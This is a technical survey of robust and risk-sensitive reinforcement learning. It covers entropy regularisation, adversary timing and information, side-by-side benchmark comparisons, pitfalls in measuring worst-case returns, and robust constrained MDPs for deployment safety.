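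If the transitions are uncertain, the regulariser also depends on the value function, because moving probability between two next states lowers the expected value only if their values differ. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that the robust value of a policy then equals its regularised value. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives related formulas that express the robust return in terms of values under the nominal model, including one for uncertainty sets with a single limit on the total error across all states.

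### Entropy as robustness

Maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) reinforcement learning uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities as its regulariser. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the agent earns a bonus for acting unpredictably. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, give the example of a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. Ordinary training produced a policy that used one route, which a new barrier then blocked, while the MaxEnt policy used many routes, some of which avoided the barrier.

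They prove that MaxEnt RL maximises the worst-case return over a particular set of reward functions. For a single decision with k actions, one such set contains every alternative reward r̃ with

Σ e^(r(a) − r̃(a)) ≤ k

The worst average reward over this set is the original average plus the entropy minus log k. Since log k is constant, it doesn't affect which policy is best. The adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising the rewards of others. With three actions, it can lower one reward by at most log 3, or about 1.1.

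The errors in the startup problem are different. When p falls from 0.9 to 0.3, all three payoffs fall, and the risky action's payoff falls by 12. With a bonus equal to the entropy, a MaxEnt agent trained at p = 0.9 takes the risky action 94% of the time and loses 3.7 on average at p = 0.3. A larger bonus makes the agent more random, but even choosing each action a third of the time would lose 1 on average. The worst-case choice is the cautious action, which earns 0.6, so no entropy bonus can produce it.

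For changes in the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound on the worst-case return instead of an equality. The agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of the original reward and so requires the original to be positive. Computing it may also require knowing how random each transition is. The size of the set of models the bound covers depends partly on the policy's entropy, so the designer doesn't choose that set directly. In their experiments, only relatively large entropy bonuses gave robust policies.

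The connection also holds in the other direction, but with little practical benefit. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of reward functions, there is some reward for which a MaxEnt agent learns a robust policy. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so computing it requires solving the robust problem first.

### Who moves first

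In the common formula, the adversary chooses after seeing the policy. Reversing the order gives the agent an advantage, because it can respond to the adversary's choice.

Li and Shapiro give an example with two actions, left and right. Left fails with probability q, right fails with probability 1 − q, and success gives a reward of 1. The adversary can choose any q that is at most 1/4 or at least 3/4. If the agent moves first, its best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives an expected reward of 0.5 whatever q is. If the adversary moves first, it chooses 1/4 or 3/4, and the agent picks the better action for an expected reward of 0.75. A designer who computed 0.75 would overstate what a fixed policy can guarantee.

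The gap disappears if the adversary can choose any q between 0 and 1, because q = 1/2 then limits every policy to 0.5. Li and Shapiro prove that the order of moves never matters when the set of models available in each state is convex and the agent can randomise. Without randomisation, an agent that moves first in this example can guarantee only 0. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) shows that for factor models, where a few shared distributions determine all the transitions, the agent has an optimal deterministic policy.

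### What the adversary can see

In problems with several stages, it also matters whether the adversary chooses its models before or during the run. In what Li and Shapiro call the game formulation, the adversary sees the current state before it chooses. In their static formulation, it commits to a transition function for every stage before the run starts. These functions can differ between stages, so "static" is broader here than in "static uncertainty", where one model holds throughout.

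Suppose a drone flies through a northern or a southern valley with equal probability, and the wind makes one of them impassable. If the adversary fixes the wind beforehand, the drone gets through half the time. If the adversary can set the wind after seeing the drone's position, the drone never gets through. The possible winds are the same in both cases, but only the first case describes ordinary weather, which doesn't respond to where the drone is.

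The two formulations have the same value for rectangular sets, because an adversary that can choose separately for every state can make those choices in advance. The wind example isn't rectangular, since the same wind affects both valleys. Grand-Clément points to recent work on which rectangularity conditions are necessary, not just sufficient, for dynamic programming.

Li and Shapiro also find that an adversary gains nothing from remembering the past if the agent's policy depends only on the current state and stage. Giving both sides memory does not change the value either. Giving memory to the agent alone can help it, but only in problems where the order of moves matters.

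None of these results covers the case where a single unknown model stays fixed for the whole run. In that case, memory can raise the guaranteed return, as it did in Grand-Clément's three-state example.

### One draw or many

Tail risk also depends on how often the model is redrawn, even when the distribution over models is the same. Suppose an agent takes the middle action in ten ventures, with p equally likely to be 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The expected total is 28 whether p stays fixed or changes before each venture. If p stays fixed, the worst third of cases has p = 0.3 and an expected total of 4. If p is redrawn independently each time, good and bad draws partly cancel, and the expected total averages 21.3 over the worst third of sequences.

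A planner that takes the worst third separately at each venture also gets 4. This is correct for a fixed p but far too low for the tail of the total when p is redrawn. A designer therefore has to state how long each model lasts and whether the tail refers to single steps or whole runs, because the set M alone doesn't specify either.

### Exact and approximate minima

The formula also assumes that the adversary finds the exact minimum, whereas Rajeswaran and colleagues' algorithm estimates it from samples. Suppose one model in 1,000 causes a disaster. The algorithm draws many batches of 240 models, and about one batch in five includes the disastrous model. With ε = 0.1, that model should have 1% of the weight in the objective, and it makes up about 1% of the runs the algorithm keeps, on average. The sampling therefore approximates CVaR reasonably well, but a weight of 1% may be too small to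 prevent the disaster.

A learned opponent could put all its weight on the model where the policy performs worst, but only if it finds that model during training. If it doesn't, the policy has trained against a smaller set of models than the designer specified, and nobody knows which ones are missing. Two training runs with the same objective and the same permitted disturbances can therefore solve different problems.

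## Which formulation does best in side-by-side tests?

No formulation comes first in every published test. Worst-case training has usually done best on models far from the nominal one, and averaging has done best close to it. Learned adversaries have mixed results, and on several tasks domain randomization beat them even on worst-case scores. The ranking depends heavily on which models the testers pick and whether they report the average or lowest return.

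The startup problem shows this with exact numbers. Suppose we test three agents from earlier sections. The nominal agent always takes the risky action, the soft-robust agent with equal weights takes the middle one, and the worst-case agent takes the cautious one.

| Test values of p | Score | Nominal agent | Soft-robust agent | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | average | 2 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
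| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | lowest | −4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | average | 8 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | average | −7 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.5, 0.7 | lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Each agent does best in at least one row. The worst-case agent has the best average score when the test models are bad enough, and the soft-robust agent has the best worst-case score when the test models are mild.

Scores also depend on how well each algorithm optimises its objective. If the worst-case agent still takes the risky action 5% of the time when training stops, its lowest return over the first three models drops from 0.6 to 0.37, below the soft-robust agent's 0.4. A test can therefore rank one algorithm above another whose objective, if fully optimised, would score higher.

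### Early tests of averaging against the worst case

In 2018, Derman and colleagues compared ordinary, robust and soft-robust agents on three problems. On the original startup problem, they trained each agent for 3,000 episodes and tested it for 600 episodes at each success probability. The ordinary agent earned the most when success was likely and the least when it was unlikely. The robust agent's reward was stable but lower than the soft-robust agent's. They present this as evidence that averaging avoids excessive caution.

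The paper's payoffs suggest another explanation for the gap between the two agents. As the first section noted, the intermediate strategy beats teaching at every success probability in the uncertainty set, so an exact worst-case planner would choose it. An exact soft-robust planner would choose it too, because the first set of weights gives an average probability of 0.368, at which the intermediate strategy earns about 1,777 and teaching 736. Since the two objectives favour the same strategy here, the gap must come from how the agents learned.

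The cart-pole test used deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of each action with a neural network. The ordinary agent did well near the nominal pole length and worse at extreme lengths, while the robust agent's return stayed stable. The soft-robust agent beat the robust one near the nominal length and beat the ordinary one on longer poles.

In the third problem, an agent must swing a pendulum upright. Derman and colleagues drew ten masses around a nominal mass of 2 and trained with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. They ran 800 test episodes for each mass. Because returns varied greatly between episodes, they scored each agent by its best average over 200 episodes. If those are the 200 best episodes, a policy that succeeds only a quarter of the time could get a perfect score. The soft-robust agent compared well on this measure, but it leaves out the failures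 that robust training is meant to prevent. Derman and colleagues also don't mention repeating the training from different random starts, so luck in a single run could explain some of the differences.

Mankowitz and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2019 on nine simulated control tasks. Their robust agent worked like the soft-robust one described earlier, except that it used the lowest of the next-state values under three models instead of their average. Little else differs between the two agents, so this is a cleaner comparison of the two objectives than most.

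Each agent was trained for 30,000 episodes, with five repeats, and then tested on three new values of a physical parameter. The worst-case agent beat the ordinary agent on all nine tasks. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary agent on every task except Cheetah Run, but did not beat the worst-case agent. On one walking task, the worst-case agent learned to drag a leg, while the ordinary agent walked with a regular gait.

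Mankowitz and colleagues also compared the worst-case and ordinary agents on a simulated robot hand that must turn a cube to a given orientation. The worst-case agent did better, especially with smaller cubes.

They then tested a wider range of values on two of the nine tasks, starting at the nominal model. The soft-robust agent led at first but fell behind the worst-case agent as the perturbations grew. This agrees with the cart-pole results of Derman and colleagues. Both robust agents were competitive with the ordinary agent at the nominal model.

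### Where the test models lie

The new test values were mostly outside the range used in training, as these five tasks show.

| Task | Parameter | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | pole length (m) | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cartpole Swingup | pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Pendulum Swingup | ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
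| Walker Walk | thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Cheetah Run | torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |

Across all nine tasks, only three of the 27 test values lie within the training range, and the rest lie beyond one end of it. If the training model at that end is also the hardest, the worst-case agent concentrates on it, while the soft-robust agent gives it a weight of one third. Because that model is the closest to the test, the comparison then favours the worst-case agent, as in the fourth row of the startup table. This test design is reasonable if the designer expects deployment to drift in that direction, for example towards heavier loads, but the direction is often unknown.

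The worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to those 24 values because they lie outside the uncertainty set. Good results on them are evidence that the policy generalises beyond that set, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

The choice of nominal model also affects the comparison. Mankowitz and colleagues used the smallest perturbation in each uncertainty set as the nominal model, which they say was meant to highlight how well robust policies cope with growing perturbations. When they switched to the middle or largest value on Cartpole Balance, close to the test values, all three agents performed about equally well. On Pendulum Swingup, the middle value was still far from the test values, and the robust agent clearly performed best.

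Another experiment, on Cartpole Balance, varied the uncertainty set by replacing the largest training pole length with 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres. The test poles were 2.0 to 2.3 metres long. Both robust agents were close to optimal when the new length was near the test lengths. Their returns fell when it was 3.5 metres, though they still did much better than the ordinary agent. The set with 3.5 metres spans all the test lengths, but it makes the agent prepare for a pole about 50% longer than any tested.

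On Pendulum Swingup, the test values ran from 1.5 to 1.7, and returns rose as the largest training value moved closer to them. So the position of the uncertainty set can matter as much as the choice between an average and a minimum. As Mankowitz and colleagues note, researchers commonly choose both the training and the test values by hand. This lets them place the set well, but a designer who has never measured the deployment environment can't do the same.

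Recorded data can help in choosing the uncertainty set. In another experiment, Mankowitz and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the next state from between 100 and one million recorded transitions per pole length or mass, and used these networks as the uncertainty set. With little data, both the predictions and the policies were poor. With more data, the policies did better than policies trained on the exact simulator models, especially under large perturbations. With still more data, this advantage disappeared. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that small prediction errors acted as extra adversarial examples around the true next state. If so, part of the gain came from accidentally widening the uncertainty set.

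### Worst-case training against domain randomization

The worst-case agent receives three next states for every one that an ordinary agent receives, and this extra data might explain its lead. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this by training the ordinary agent for three times as many episodes. The ordinary agent's results did not improve and sometimes got worse, apparently because it overfitted to the nominal model.

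An agent trained with domain randomization on the same three models did significantly worse than the worst-case agent on both tasks tested, Cartpole Balance and Pendulum Swingup. This suggests that variety in the training models doesn't by itself explain the worst-case agent's lead. On Pendulum Swingup, domain randomization improved with 100 models but still didn't beat the worst-case agent, which used three. Extra models help mainly if they bring training closer to the test conditions. A hundred masses between 1.0 and 1.4 kg, for instance, would all be lighter than the lightest test mass.

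Later studies added learned adversaries. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022) introduced M2TD3, which optimises a policy's performance under the least favourable physical parameters. M2TD3 builds on TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. The paper compared it with domain randomization and RARL (Pinto et al., 2017), using ten training runs for each method. It also tested a softer version of M2TD3 that puts less emphasis on the worst case to improve average performance.

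*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports worst-case scores for the same methods and for its own method, IWOCS, which solves a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. The table gives averages over ten runs with standard errors. The number after each task is how many physical parameters vary. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | M2TD3 | Softer M2TD3 | Domain randomization | RARL | IWOCS |
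|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 4.13 ± 0.11 | 3.92 ± 0.14 | 1.64 ± 0.13 | −1.77 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 1.13 |
| Ant 3 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.20 | −0.32 ± 0.03 | −2.38 ± 0.07 | −0.52 ± 0.74 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2.61 ± 0.16 | 2.82 ± 0.16 | 2.12 ± 0.13 | −0.70 ± 0.05 | 1.81 ± 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 0.93 ± 0.21 | 1.53 ± 0.23 | 1.09 ± 0.06 | −0.81 ± 0.07 | 0.25 ± 0.23 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.33 ± 0.28 | 5.79 ± 0.29 | 4.68 ± 0.15 | 3.34 ± 0.89 | 32.68 ± 0.54 |

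Domain randomization had a higher worst-case score than RARL on all five tasks, although it maximises an average. M2TD3 beat domain randomization on four of them. The softer version of M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than M2TD3 itself on three tasks, although most of those differences are small compared with their standard errors. If both algorithms had found exact optima, the softer one could not have scored higher on the worst case. IWOCS scored about six times as high as any other method in the table on Hopper 2 but fell well behind M2TD3 on Ant 2. Because the results differ this much between tasks, an overall ranking is hard to defend.

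*RRLS* (2024), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, compared ordinary TD3, domain randomization, RARL, M2TD3 and the noisy-action method of Tessler and colleagues over ten runs. M2TD3, RARL and domain randomization all had better worst-case scores than ordinary TD3. Domain randomization beat RARL on this measure except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, where RARL was ahead.

*RRLS* also measured the average return over a uniform distribution on the uncertainty set. RARL had a lower average than ordinary TD3 on most tasks, although its worst case was better. M2TD3 had a higher average than ordinary TD3, so training for the worst case doesn't have to lower the average. An ordinary agent optimises for one nominal model, so its average over many models can be well below the best possible.

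The two sets of results disagree about HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the earlier table puts domain randomization ahead of RARL. *RRLS* also seems inconsistent about HalfCheetah, since it says domain randomization does better than robust methods there, possibly because the task doesn't need a conservative estimate of returns. *RRLS* acknowledges that such variation makes definitive comparisons difficult.

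### Mean returns and tail returns

Lobo and colleagues tested their combination of the average return and CVaR on a simulated pest-control problem. A farmer observes the pest population, which has 51 possible levels, and chooses among five actions that use increasingly strong pesticides. The reward is the value of the crop minus the cost of pesticide. They computed a posterior distribution over models from 300 transitions recorded in a single episode, then drew 100 models from it. CVaR covered the worst 30% of models and had the same weight as the average return.

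The nominal policy is the best one for the average of the sampled models, which makes it a soft-robust policy in Derman and colleagues' terms. It had the highest average return, but also a significant probability of losing more than $5,000. A robust policy designed for the percentile criterion reduced this risk, but it lowered the average return and did not account for the size of the largest losses. The combined objective gave a better trade-off between average return and risk than either of two earlier percentile methods.

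The scoring suited the new method because Lobo and colleagues measured the average and the tail, which their objective combines, while the percentile methods aim at a different quantity. The percentile methods also have no setting for the balance between average and tail, so Lobo and colleagues added one by shrinking the uncertainty sets in proportion to λ, a use the sets weren't designed for. They evaluated all policies under the posterior distribution, so the comparison would change if the posterior were wrong.

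The choice of score also matters for Rajeswaran and colleagues' results in the previous section. The setting with the highest mean did not have the highest 10th percentile, so which setting is best depends on which of the two scores is used.

A second experiment by Lobo and colleagues tested whether the trade-off carried over to new models. They used a tumour-growth simulator in which the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. They trained five agents with each algorithm on 100 sampled models and tested them on 50 others. On the training models, giving more weight to either the tail or the average return improved that return, but this pattern did not hold consistently on the test models. Tuning the weight on training models may therefore not give the balance a designer wants at deployment.

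With the right weight, Lobo and colleagues' combined method did better than the purely average and purely worst-case agents on both measures. But they tried three weights for their own method and only one setting for each rival. If all the agents were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of three would beat a single rival three times out of four. The tail in this experiment was the worst 10% of models, which is only five models in the test set. A dangerous model that makes up 1% of the distribution has about a 60% chance of being absent from 50 samples.

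### Adversarial methods in 2026

Wu and colleagues compared their new method with four earlier adversarial methods on four control tasks, using five training runs for each. Every fifth training round, they measured the average return without an opponent over a range of masses, friction levels and similar parameters. Their method scored highest on all four tasks. After training, they also froze each adversarial policy and trained a new opponent against it. The table shows the average returns and standard deviations for some of the methods. QARL is the curriculum method of Reddi and colleagues, and SAC (soft actor-critic) is the learning algorithm these methods build on.

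| Task | Ordinary SAC, no opponent | RARL, new opponent | QARL, new opponent | New method, new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 261 ± 56 | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 ± 160 | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275 ± 62 | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

The new method has the highest average in every row, but five runs are too few to be confident in most of the differences. On Hopper-Stand, it beats RARL by 37 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 99. With this much variation, each method would need roughly 145 runs before the difference reached twice its standard error. On Cartpole-Balance, almost every agent scores within a point of the others, which is too close to rank them.

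Wu and colleagues also describe their method as less variable. On Cheetah-Run, its results varied less than those of RARL and QARL, but more than those of CAT, another adversarial method. On Hopper-Stand, its results varied more than RARL's.

The figures for ordinary SAC come from episodes without an opponent because, according to Wu and colleagues, SAC has no adversary. However, anyone can train an opponent against a frozen SAC policy, as Pinto and colleagues did for ordinary policies in 2017. Without that test, the table compares adversarial methods with each other but doesn't show how much adversarial training helps under attack.

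The comparison also omits domain randomization and distributionally robust methods. Kim and Sreenath's experiments, also from 2026, come closer to comparing the families because they test a method based on a KL ball against RARL. But their method also trains on several simulators with different physics, so its lower crash rate can't be attributed to the KL ball alone. The natural control would be a method that averages over the same simulators with fixed weights.

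### Equal data and equal tuning

A method can also win because its underlying learning algorithm is better. The 2022 M2TD3 paper replaced RARL's original learner, TRPO, with DDPG to make the comparison fairer. However, M2TD3 and domain randomization both used TD3, which was designed to fix weaknesses in DDPG. The paper also included a DDPG version of M2TD3, which allows a fairer comparison with RARL.

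The same paper changed RARL's adversary so that it chooses physical parameters such as mass, instead of pushing on the robot's body. The adversary can choose different values in each state, but the worst-case score is computed with fixed parameters. RARL therefore trained against a more powerful adversary than it faced in the test, which may have made its policies too conservative for that test. Because of the changed adversary, a low RARL score in this comparison is also weak evidence about training with external forces.

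Small changes in tuning can have large effects. Wu and colleagues tried several weights for the penalty that keeps their two critics close together. On Walker-Run, reducing the weight from 0.001 to 0.0001 raised the average robustness score from 205 to 264. That 59-point gain is larger than the 42-point gap between their method and RARL in the test with new opponents, although the two tests measure different things. A fair comparison would test the same number of settings for every method and select among them using models that don't appear in the final test.

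Methods can also differ in the information they are given. *RRLS* tests policies on the same uncertainty set that the robust methods train on, while ordinary TD3 trains on a single model. Its average score is exactly the objective of domain randomization with uniform sampling, and its worst-case score is the objective of M2TD3. This design can test how well an algorithm optimises its objective, but it can't show how a policy performs when the designer has chosen the wrong range. The 2019 tests by Mankowitz and colleagues address that question, though mostly for errors in one direction.

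### Measuring the worst case

Testers usually estimate a worst-case return by running the policy on a finite number of models and reporting the lowest average return. The estimate is too high if the real worst model lies between the ones they tried. It can also be too low, because the lowest average tends to come from a model where the sampled episodes went unusually badly by chance.

Suppose a policy's average return is 100 under every model, and each estimate of that average has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of 10 estimates will be about 85 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 will be about 68. A grid with ten values for each of three parameters has 1,000 models. Two papers that test the same policy on grids of different sizes can therefore report very different worst cases. Testers can avoid this downward error by running new episodes on the model that looked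 worst and reporting only those results.

Averaging over training runs also hides the runs that failed. If nine runs produce policies with a worst-case return of 100 and one produces a policy with a worst-case return of 0, the reported average is 90, which matches none of the ten. IWOCS's score of 0.90 on Ant 2 has a standard error of 1.13 over ten runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.6. Someone who trains one policy with IWOCS can't expect a result close to the average. Publishing the worst-case return of every run would show how many are good enough to deploy.

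## Does a robust return make a deployment safe?

A robust return does not by itself make a deployment safe. It is a bound on expected reward, while safety usually means a limit on something else, such as the share of trips that end in a collision. The bound also holds only under conditions that a deployment may not meet.

### A floor on return is not a limit on harm

Suppose a delivery robot may work on rough or polished floors. On rough floors, its policy earns an average return of 10, and the robot collides on 1% of trips. On polished floors, the robot moves faster and the average return is 12, but it brakes badly and collides on 8% of trips. The operator accepts collisions on at most 5% of trips.

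The policy earns its lowest return, 10, on rough floors, where it meets the collision limit. A designer who checks only the rough-floor model would approve the policy, although it breaks the limit on polished floors. A learned opponent that gains whatever reward the robot loses would also choose rough floors, so training would concentrate on the safer floor. Averaging the two models with equal weights would also miss the violation, because the average collision rate is 4.5%, which is within the limit.

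One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each collision. With a penalty of 20, the policy scores 9.8 on rough floors and 10.4 on polished ones, so rough floors are still the worst case. Polished floors become the worst case only when the penalty exceeds about 29. With a penalty of 100, the scores are 9 and 4, and robust training would then try to improve the policy on polished floors. But reward can still make up for collisions. With the same penalty, a faster policy that earns 20 on polished floors and collides on 15% of trips scores 5 there, which is higher than the original policy's 4.

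### Constraints that apply to every model

A constrained MDP keeps reward and harm apart. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy has to keep its expected total cost, C_p(π), within a budget B. A robust constrained MDP applies both requirements to a whole uncertainty set. In the version that Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, study, the problem amounts to

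max over π of min over p in P of J_p(π), subject to max over p in P of C_p(π) ≤ B

The minimum return and the maximum cost are each taken over the whole set, so they can come from different models. For the delivery robot, return is lowest on rough floors and cost is highest on polished floors. The policy's worst cost is 8%, so it fails the cost constraint.

If the deployed model is in P, a policy that satisfies the constraint has an expected cost of at most B, but this is an average over episodes. An expected 0.05 collisions per trip could mean one collision on 5% of trips or five collisions on 1% of them. Ma and colleagues mention other methods that limit the tail of the cost distribution instead.

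A designer can also combine a worst-case constraint with an average return. In the startup problem, suppose the cost is the amount lost on failure and the budget for the average cost is 1. At p = 0.3, the risky action loses 7 on average, the middle one 1.4 and the cautious one nothing. Taking the middle action 71% of the time and the cautious one otherwise gives an average loss of 1 at p = 0.3 and less at 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights on the three models, this policy returns 2.34 on average, nearly twice the cautious action's 1.2.

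### When the penalty method fails

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ and trains on the sum. It raises λ when the policy violates the constraint and lowers λ when the policy satisfies it with a margin. For a single known model, standard results guarantee that some λ gives the correct optimal value. Ma and colleagues show with a two-state example that this guarantee can fail when the model is uncertain.

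The first state could represent a machine at work, which earns 1 per step, and the second an inspection, which earns nothing. The machine always returns to work after an inspection. At work, it can carry on or request an inspection, which takes place with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The constraint requires a minimum discounted number of inspections. In the worst model for reward, this probability is 0.75, because inspections then interrupt work most often, but in the worst model for the constraint it is 0.25.

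With γ = 0.5 and a required minimum of 0.1, the best stationary policy requests an inspection 42% of the time. The table compares it with the two extreme policies. The last three columns show the guaranteed reward plus λ times the guaranteed inspections.

| Requests an inspection | Guaranteed reward | Guaranteed inspections | Sum at λ = 2 | at λ = 2.45 | at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
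| 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.1 | 1.927 | 1.972 | 2.027 |
| Always | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.899 | 1.999 | 2.121 |

No λ makes the middle row best. Below about 2.45, the sum is highest for never requesting an inspection, which breaks the constraint. Above it, the sum is highest for always requesting one, which loses 0.27 of reward to inspections the constraint doesn't require. If the model were known, each step would count towards either reward or inspections, so the two discounted totals would add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 2 under every policy. At λ = 1, every policy, including the right one, would then tie.

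The Lagrangian method also gives an optimal value of 1.755, slightly more than the 1.727 that a stationary policy can achieve. An agent could reach 1.755 by choosing one of the two extreme policies at random before the run and keeping to it. But it would choose the policy without inspections 55% of the time, and the constraint would hold only on average over that random choice.

Training can fail even with the right λ. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two models, one worst for the objective and the other worst for the constraint. A change that improves the objective under the first model worsens the constraint under the second. The two gradients cancel, and training stops at a policy that is suboptimal even for the weighted sum.

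Dynamic programming doesn't solve this problem either. In an ordinary constrained MDP, the weighted sum is the return of a single MDP with a modified reward. With an uncertain model, the sum adds values from two different models. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) points out that robust value iteration can't find the best policy for this sum, even at a fixed λ.

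The 2024 paper proposed to avoid the conflict by following one gradient at a time, either the objective's or the constraint's, and claimed that its algorithm always finds a near-optimal policy. An erratum has withdrawn this claim. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, found the error and proved that no efficient algorithm can always do this unless P = NP. Even deciding whether any stationary policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard, including for sa-rectangular sets, for which planning without constraints is easy.

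They also give an example without constraints, with three states, two actions and two models. The worst-case cost is 0.505 for always taking one action and 0.1 for always taking the other. Any small change to the first policy raises the worst-case cost, so gradient training that starts at that policy and takes small steps stays there. They prove that this can't happen if every policy has a single worst transition function and runs can start in any state.

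These results concern the search for a policy, which is much harder than checking a finished one. In a small problem with a rectangular set, dynamic programming can compute a policy's worst expected cost for each constraint separately. A designer can therefore train with a method that has no guarantee and still verify the result. But a safe policy may exist even if the search fails to find one.

### Methods for training within a cost limit

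The simplest approach extends domain randomization to constraints by requiring the average cost over the randomized simulators to stay within a limit. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that this doesn't ensure safety on the real system, because the real cost can exceed the simulated average by an amount that depends on the policy and on the mismatch between the simulated and real dynamics. *SPiDR* therefore applies the limit to an upper bound on the real cost. For instance, a policy that violates a rule on 4% of simulated runs fails a 5% limit if the mismatch could add 2 percentage points. The designer still needs a valid bound on the mismatch.

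A second approach gives costly models more weight. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a distribution over models and apply a risk measure to both reward and cost at every step. One of these measures, the Wang transform, gives the worst share u of models a total weight of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and η sets the degree of caution. Suppose three equally likely models have violation rates of 1%, 4% and 10%. Their plain average is 5%, which just meets a 5% limit. At η = 0.75, the weights become about 0.12, 0.26 and 0.63, and the adjusted rate is 7.4%, so the policy fails.

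Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to a distributionally robust problem with one ambiguity set for reward and another for cost. Their method needs data from only one training environment and does not require a learned opponent. They report robust performance and safety over a range of perturbed control tasks. However, the constraint still applies to a weighted average, so a policy with violation rates of 0%, 0% and 7.9% would pass the same test with an adjusted rate of 4.9%.

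Ma and colleagues apply the limit to the worst model. Their algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), avoids weighted sums:

1. It estimates the policy's worst-case return and its worst-case value for each constraint.
2. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, the next update improves only that constraint.
3. If the policy meets every constraint but its return has fallen below the best so far, the next update improves only the return.
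4. If the policy meets every constraint and its return is high enough, the algorithm stores the policy and raises the target for the return.

The theorem by Ma and colleagues bounds the remaining violation by δ, which consists of a term that shrinks with more training and a term proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set. The diameter is the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. More training can't remove the second term, so the guarantee is looser for a wider set. An earlier version of the theorem left out the second term, and they corrected it after public review. The proof assumes accurate estimates and enough exploration under the worst model.

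In a grid world with obstacles, RRPO learned a longer, safer path, while a method that ignored model uncertainty took the shortest one, which risks breaking the limit if the floor is slippery. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, Ma and colleagues added a cost for exceeding a speed of 0.06. When they raised gravity by 20%, from 0.0025 to 0.003, RRPO incurred much less cost than the same non-robust method.

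A third test used HalfCheetah with a limit on energy use. An ordinary robust policy gradient had the highest return of the three methods but exceeded the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and had a higher return than a robust Lagrangian method. As in the delivery-robot example, ranking the methods by robust return would put the one that exceeded the limit first.

### Safety at every step

A budget on expected cost allows some violations. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, use a stricter rule, under which the system has to satisfy the constraint in every state it visits. They measure safety by the lowest margin along the whole run:

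safety value = max over π of min over opponents of the lowest h(s) along the run

where h(s) is zero or more in an acceptable state and negative otherwise. States with a safety value of at least zero form the robust invariant set, the states from which some policy can stay safe whatever the permitted disturbances do.

The robust invariant set can be much smaller than the set of states that look safe now. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s², but 100 metres if ice reduces braking to 2 m/s². If both conditions are possible, a car heading for a wall 50 metres away at this speed is outside the robust invariant set, even though it has not hit anything.

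Li and colleagues train two policies against two opponents, one that tries to cause a safety violation and one that tries to lower the return. The safety policy learns to keep the safety margin as large as possible. The task policy pursues reward inside the invariant set, using only actions that keep the system in the set. Outside the set, it copies the safety policy to reduce the violation.

The exact version provably converges for finite, deterministic problems. The practical version uses neural networks for both policies and both opponents, so a learned opponent can again miss the worst case. In tests, the practical version achieved high returns and persistent safety, with no opponent and against each kind of opponent.

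### Beyond the edge of the set

All these guarantees apply only if the deployed model belongs to the set. In the startup problem, the lowest success probability in the set is 0.3, so the guarantees would not apply if the true value were 0.1.

| Action | Worst expected payoff in the set | Expected payoff at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | −4 | −8 |
| Middle | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.2 |

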